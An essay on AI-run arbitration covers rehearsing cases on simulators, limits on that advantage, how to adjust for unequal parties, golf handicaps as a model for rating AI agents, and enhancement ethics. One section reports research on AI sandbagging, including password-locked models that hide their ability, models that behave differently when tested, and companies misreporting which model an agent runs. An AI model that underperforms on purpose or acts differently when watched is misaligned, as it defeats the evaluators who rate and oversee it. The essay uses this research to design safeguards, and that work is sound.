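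The association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, describes the users as legal teams, businesses and counsel, which leaves out consumers without lawyers. One party uploads material for both sides, corrects the model's summaries and receives a simulated decision with reasons. It may use the tool to test strategies before or during an arbitration. The simulator covers commercial and construction cases decided on documents, with some exceptions. In the association's *Panelist Spotlight* (2026), Mike Pipkin, an early tester of the AI Arbitrator, said that with the simulator lawyers "can run multiple scenarios for clients".

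*American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the simulated decision may also help a party decide whether to settle. Settling can save both sides money. But the simulation also makes Galanter's strategy easier, because a repeat player can settle the disputes it expects to lose and take the rest to a decision.

The rehearsal is imperfect because the user has to guess what the opponent will file, and the human arbitrator may change the real draft. It would be more accurate if the AI referee decided alone.

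### What testing many drafts gains

Suppose the phone company has an evenly balanced case and writes n drafts that rely on the same evidence. Their true chances of winning average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation s of 5 percentage points. The company runs each draft k times on a copy of the referee and files the one that wins most often. Each run gives only a win or a loss, so a draft's measured win rate has a typical error e of about 50/√k points. Compared with filing a draft at random, the company gains on average about

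a × s² / √(s² + e²)

where a is the average height of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.5 for 10 drafts and 2.5 for 100.

| Drafts | Runs of each draft | Total runs | Average gain in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 8.9 points |
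| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 11.5 points |

With 100 drafts and 100 test runs of each, the draft chosen for coming first wins about 68 per cent of its runs, partly through luck. Its true chance of winning is only about 59 per cent.

A real company could gain more by using the simulator's reasons to improve its drafts, but it would gain less if the simulator only resembled the referee. For example, if the drafts' effects on the simulator and on the referee had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would halve.

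### Ways to limit the advantage

Letting both parties choose the AI model helps the side that knows the models better. In Egan and colleagues' model of consumer arbitration, letting each side strike six arbitrators instead of four lowers the average award by 6 percentage points, because only the firms know how to use the extra strikes. If consumers were equally well informed, the median award would match the arbitrators' median view of what is fair.

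Published records could provide that information. A model's past win rates would be misleading, because firms choose which disputes to settle. The service should instead run each model on a fixed set of disputes and publish how often it sides with the customer and how often a change of wording alters its decision. Customers' AI agents could read these results, though most customers would not. Egan and colleagues find that a well-informed consumer still faces a pool that leans towards firms unless all other consumers are informed too. A free AI agent that checks the records for every customer could therefore do more than specialist lawyers who serve only a few.

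The Wolters Kluwer article recommends lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a right to challenge the choice, and panels of several models. Drawing the model at random after the parties have filed would also make rehearsal less useful. Suppose the company knows only that it will get one of five models, and the effects of its drafts on any two models have a correlation of 0.3. If it spreads 10,000 runs evenly across the five, its gain from 100 drafts falls from 8.9 to 4.6 points. But a random draw cannot correct a lean that all the models share. ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each ruled for Lemon in at least 94 of the 99 disputes, so a draw between them would seldom change the result.

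A new version of the model makes rehearsals with the old one less reliable, but it can also change who wins, as Opus 4.8 did. Before adopting an update, the service should rerun the fixed set of disputes and publish the differences. It should also keep the old version for cases already under way, which it can promise only if the model's developer will keep that version available.

If both sides can use the simulator equally, their gains should largely cancel out. The service could give each side 20 free runs and no more, which would limit the company's gain in this example to about 1 point. Charging both sides the same price would not equalize their use, because the customer would not pay for 10,000 runs over a 900-euro bill. The 20-run limit would fail if the referee were a commercial model with published instructions, since the company could then build its own copy.

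### Predictable decisions without rehearsal

Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make it harder for parties to rehearse their cases, but the rule of law requires that people can find out how a referee will apply the rules to them. If both sides know that a missing warning cancels the charge, the customer can decide whether to complain and the company can decide whether to pay. Secrecy would also hurt the customer more than the company, because a company with a thousand disputes can learn from its own results how the referee tends to rule.

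These aims conflict less if the referee's decisions depend predictably on the facts and the law but hardly at all on wording. The service could then publish the rules, the referee's instructions and sample decisions. In the calculation above, s measures how much the choice of draft matters. If s is halved from 5 points to 2.5, the company gains 2.8 points from 10,000 runs instead of 8.9, even though it still has an exact copy of the referee. Rehearsal could still show the company which facts to leave out, so the referee would also have to order the company to produce the message log.

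## Deciding who is stronger and by how much

A referee can require whoever keeps a record to produce it without deciding which party is stronger. But adjustments such as extra hearing time, a free advocate or a handicap apply to a particular party, so the referee needs a fact to trigger them. This trigger can be a party's legal category, a measurement of its capability, or its conduct in the case.

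### Three triggers

**Legal category** is the quickest test to apply. European law on unfair contract terms protects consumers, defined as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. In *Costea* (2015), a Romanian lawyer had borrowed from a bank and secured the loan on his law firm's building. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could still be a consumer if the loan had nothing to do with his work, since even a lawyer has to accept a bank's standard terms. A baker who signs a phone contract for her shop gets no protection from this law, though she may understand the contract less well than the lawyer would.

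Such a rule has no known error rate, because applying it doesn't involve testing anyone's ability. It is fairly hard to game, though a buyer can pretend that a business purchase was private, and a large firm can bid through a small subsidiary. American small-business programmes limit the second trick by counting the staff or revenue of affiliated companies.

**Measured capability** should fit the parties better, provided the referee measures the right thing. Legal aid groups funded by America's Legal Services Corporation can generally help only people with incomes up to 125 per cent of the official poverty guideline. This tests whether people can afford a lawyer, not how well they can argue. A retired lawyer with a small pension may qualify, while a shop worker who reads poorly but earns slightly too much does not. Applicants can also hide income. Past results mislead in a different way,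 because a firm that settles its weak cases will look stronger than it is.

**Conduct in the case** shows directly where a party is struggling. Rule 56(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a judge is asked to decide a case without a trial and one side has not properly answered the other's claim about a fact. The judge may give that side another chance or treat the fact as undisputed. Whether the rule applies depends on what went wrong in the case, not on who the party is. A party may leave a point unanswered because it did not notice it or because the true answer would hurt its case, and nobody knows how often judges mistake one for the other.

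A capable party can also stay silent on purpose, to gain time or to learn what the referee considers important. The referee can reduce the benefit by sending its question to both sides and giving the opponent equal time to reply. If the phone company doesn't answer a point about its log and the referee asks both sides about it, the company gains little more than a short delay.

### How golf measures ability

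Golf has a detailed system for measuring players who may be hiding their ability. The World Handicap System gives each player a Handicap Index, which determines roughly how many strokes that player may subtract from a score. It starts by converting each round into a Score Differential:

(113 / Slope Rating) × (adjusted score − Course Rating − conditions adjustment)

The Course Rating is the score expected of an expert on that course. The Slope Rating measures how much harder the course is for an ordinary player than for an expert, and 113 is the standard value. The conditions adjustment accounts for factors like bad weather. In normal conditions, a score of 90 on a course with a Course Rating of 72 and a Slope Rating of 126 gives a differential of 16.1.

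A golfer's Handicap Index is the average of the best 8 of their last 20 score differentials, according to the R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation*. It therefore measures what a player can do on a good day, and one deliberately bad round seldom changes it much. Sandbagging, or playing badly on purpose to raise the index, has a substantial effect only when fewer than eight good rounds remain among the last 20.

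The system also limits how far the index can rise above its lowest value in the past 365 days. A soft cap halves any increase beyond 3 strokes, and a hard cap stops the increase at 5. There is no limit on how far the index can fall. The United States Golf Association (USGA, 2024) explains that without the caps, players whose indexes had risen sharply would be more likely than consistent players to match or beat their indexes.

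Suppose a golfer with an index of 10.0 deliberately plays 20 rounds within a year, each with a differential of 18.0. Her average rises by 8 strokes. The soft cap reduces the increase to 5.5 and the hard cap reduces it to 5, so her new index is 15.0 instead of 18.0.

She then plays properly in a tournament and records a differential of 8.0. A differential at least 7 strokes better than a player's index counts as exceptional, so the system subtracts one stroke from each of her last 20 differentials. But seven of her best eight differentials still come from rounds she threw, so her average is 15.75 and the soft cap brings her index to 14.4, only 0.6 of a stroke lower than before this suspiciously good round.

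People have to catch what the formula misses. The USGA relies on peer review, in which someone who played in the same group, or who knows the player's ability, can challenge an index before the club's handicap committee, which can change it. Peer review is especially important for newcomers, because the caps do not apply until a player has 20 scores. It also matters for catching a patient cheat, who can wait more than a year until the old low index no longer counts.

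### Rating AI agents

A service that wanted to rate the parties' AI agents could copy most of this system:

| Golf | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Course Rating, Slope Rating and conditions | The difficulty of each test dispute and the strength of the opposing agent |
| Best 8 of the last 20 rounds | More weight on an agent's best results than on its average |
| Caps on increases in the index | A strength rating that can rise at once but fall only slowly |
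| Cut after an exceptional score | A new assessment when an agent argues far better than its rating predicts |
| Peer review and the committee | A right for the opponent to challenge the rating before a human reviewer |

The rating should belong to the company as well as to its agent. Otherwise the company could register a new agent for each dispute and never build up a record.

Deliberately doing badly in tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging after the golf term, is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to hide their ability unless the prompt contained a password, while a second team tried to identify them among honest models. The second team missed a model that was holding back and wrongly suspected honest ones. Hidden ability was hardest to detect when the model had learned to imitate a weaker one.

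Retraining a model on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every model that was holding back, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than password-based sandbagging. A referee could seldom use this method, because it would have to retrain the party's own model.

Psychologists who test for faked memory loss use a simpler method. On 100 questions with two possible answers, someone who knows nothing should get about 50 right. Guessing produces a score of 35 or lower less than once in 500 attempts, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to pick answers by position in the list instead of avoiding the right ones, so the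 method offers little protection. It would also miss an agent that aimed for a score of 50.

Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. The service should therefore rate agents partly on their work in real disputes, where holding back could cost their owners money.

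A company can also make itself look weaker than it is by registering a weak model and using a frontier model in the dispute. Researchers have studied the opposite fraud, in which a provider sells access to one model and secretly supplies a weaker one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a check that gives a coding agent a fixed set of tasks and compares its behaviour with records of known models. The result is evidence of the model's identity, but not proof. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a provider may legitimately change an agent's instructions or reasoning mode, which can alter its behaviour more than switching to a modified version of the model would.

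*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, comparing an agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version before the agent runs and refusing any mismatch. It tested the check only in a simulation, where the whole system ran in one place. A company that controls its own computers could report false details, so the referee would need to run both agents itself or get reliable proof of what was running.

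Even then, the company could have a frontier model write the arguments in advance and give them to the approved agent as notes. The referee needs to know how much help went into the filing, and testing the agent that submits it cannot show that.

Offering help that only a weak party wants avoids much of the problem. If the service offers everyone the same free, competent agent, a company with a better one has no reason to pretend to be weak. But a handicap helps a party at any level of ability, so every party has a reason to feign weakness.

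### When a correction does more harm than the gap

Suppose a referee hears 1,000 disputes between companies and customers, and each side is right in half of them. The company's agent is much stronger in 200 disputes, and the agents are equal in the other 800. The referee decides 30 per cent of the unequal disputes wrongly and 20 per cent of the equal ones. If it does not adjust for the gap, it makes 220 wrong decisions, 60 in the unequal disputes and 160 in the equal ones.

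Now suppose the referee can offset the gap completely, which brings the error rate in an unequal dispute back to 20 per cent. If it makes the same correction between equal agents, it creates a gap of the same size in the customer's favour, and the error rate rises to 30 per cent. Let e be the chance that the test of strength misclassifies a dispute, and assume it is the same for equal and unequal ones. The number of wrong decisions is then

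200 + 0.1 × 200e + 0.1 × 800e = 200 + 100e

The second term comes from unequal disputes that the test misses, and the third from equal disputes that the referee corrects by mistake. The referee makes 210 wrong decisions with a 10 per cent error rate, ten fewer than without the correction, and 230 with a 30 per cent error rate, ten more. The correction makes no difference to the total at an error rate of 20 per cent, which is also the share of disputes that are unequal.

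In this example, a full correction helps only if the test's error rate is lower than the share of disputes that are truly unequal. If only 5 per cent are unequal, a test that is right 90 per cent of the time does more harm than good, because most of the disputes it flags are between equals.

A smaller correction is safer because it changes only the closest decisions, and the errors it adds against one side largely replace errors against the other. Suppose the extra errors grow with the square of the remaining gap. Halving the gap then removes three-quarters of the extra errors in an unequal dispute, while a mistaken half-correction adds only a quarter as many errors as a mistaken full one. If the test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the referee makes about 216 wrong decisions with the half-correction, compared with 220 if it does nothing and 230 with the full correction. The half-correction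 is worthwhile as long as the test is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

The calculation leaves out successful cheating. If the company pretends to be weak and gets the correction, the referee adds to an existing advantage, which is worse than favouring one of two equals. Help that is harmless when misdirected avoids these risks. For example, telling a customer about the log does almost no harm if they already know it exists.

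### Enhanced and ordinary people

Philosophers have considered much wider gaps, which might arise if drugs or genetic changes made some people far more intelligent than others. Daniel Wikler asked in 2009 whether equal civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal minds. Bostrom and Savulescu (2009) set out his argument in *Human Enhancement Ethics*.

Wikler argues that people have unequal mental abilities, but that all competent adults may still deserve equal civil status. Society already restricts some adults it judges mentally incompetent, for example by stopping them from making certain financial decisions. Wikler imagines a large group of enhanced people who surpass ordinary people by as much as ordinary people now surpass those adults. He asks whether the enhanced could restrict everyone else for their own good.

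Whether enhanced people may make decisions for ordinary people might depend on what competence means. If it is relative to other people's ability, ordinary people would become incompetent simply because others had improved. If it means having enough ability to manage one's life, ordinary people seem safer, but the enhanced might build a society too complicated for them to manage. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement* explains that Wikler finds no secure right to self-determination on either account. He adds that insisting on one could unfairly burden the more intelligent, who might have to keep their society simple. He tentatively concludes that in some circumstances the enhanced could be justified in acting paternalistically, and might even have a duty to do so.

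*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes a similar risk. Adults run political institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot take part in effectively. By the same reasoning, much more capable beings might claim a right to replace today's institutions with ones that exclude ordinary humans.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, also writing in 2009, doubted that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than ordinary people have. He treated being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can give reasons, respond to them and be held accountable has crossed it, and everyone above it has the same moral status. On this view, a mathematical genius does not count for more than a neighbour who struggles with fractions. Buchanan found it hard to imagine what a higher threshold would be.

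One reply is that dogs could not imagine the human threshold either. If greater abilities place people above animals, much greater ones might place enhanced people above ordinary humans. But the comparison could also be a reason to abandon ranks of moral status and consider what each being stands to gain or lose.

A referee can treat the parties as equals in a hearing without settling this debate. It can take into account that one party risks losing a home and the other a small part of its profits, and still not rank the parties themselves. Wikler's argument also doesn't support deferring to the more capable party, because his enhanced people would restrict others for their own good, while a party to a dispute wants to win. The phone company's agent may understand the contract better than the customer or even the referee, but it is also better able to defend a mistake that favors the company,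 so the referee should accept its reading only if a check confirms it.

Protecting the weaker party against its will is harder to rule out. An AI referee might correctly predict that a customer will regret accepting 200 euros. But if the customer is confused because the company wrote a complicated contract, the referee can have the company explain the contract before considering whether to override the customer's choice. Wikler's worry about the burden on the abler party hardly applies here, because explaining one clause clearly takes the company almost no effort.

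### Objections to adjusting for ability

One objection is that adjustments punish people for investing in ability. This can be a serious drawback in a contest, where a handicap based on past results can give a firm a reason to hold back. In a dispute, whether discouraging investment does harm depends on what the investment achieves. Suppose the phone company spends 50,000 euros on an agent that wins 100 more disputes over 900 euros each, all of which the company should have lost. The company gains 40,000 euros after paying for the agent, and its customers lose 90,000. The investment leaves the parties together 50,000 euros worse off, so discouraging it does no harm.

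Investment in accurate records, unlike investment in clever argument, helps the referee find the truth. If the referee corrected for the company's overall strength, the company would benefit less from both. Correcting only for the effect of eloquence would let the company still benefit from its records.

The weaker party may also invest in becoming stronger. Douglas imagines a student who cannot afford the textbook her classmates use and takes a drug that improves her thinking. She makes it harder for them to compete, but they already had an unfair advantage, so she may not have wronged them. Similarly, a company has no grounds for complaint if it wins fewer disputes because a customer obtained a better agent.

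Another objection is that help demeans the people who receive it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that a state which compensates people for being untalented has to tell them they are inferior. A referee that announces a bonus for "the less capable party" would do much the same. It can avoid this by giving reasons that concern the case, such as "The company must produce the log because it keeps the log," rather than the customer's intelligence. The service can also offer everyone a free agent at the start, so that accepting one reveals very little about a person's ability.

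Some people will refuse help. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal society in which safe enhancements are available to all, but many people reject them because they distrust scientists and the government, and so fall behind. Bognar argues that officials must not treat these people as incompetent, because that would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion.

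It is less clear whether the refusers are owed compensation. On one view, justice requires making up for bad luck but not for bad choices. Distrust can be either, since people pick it up from the communities they grow up in but can also ignore good evidence. Bognar reasons that if society should leave the decision to each person, the disadvantage counts as a choice and the state has no duty to compensate for it. Others object that such a gap, whatever its cause, would eventually let the enhanced dominate everyone else.

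A phone customer might likewise refuse the service's free agent. The refusal may be reasonable if the company pays for the service, so the referee should not take it as a sign of incompetence. On Bognar's reasoning, the customer could not then demand a handicap to make up for arguing alone, but the company would still have to produce its log.
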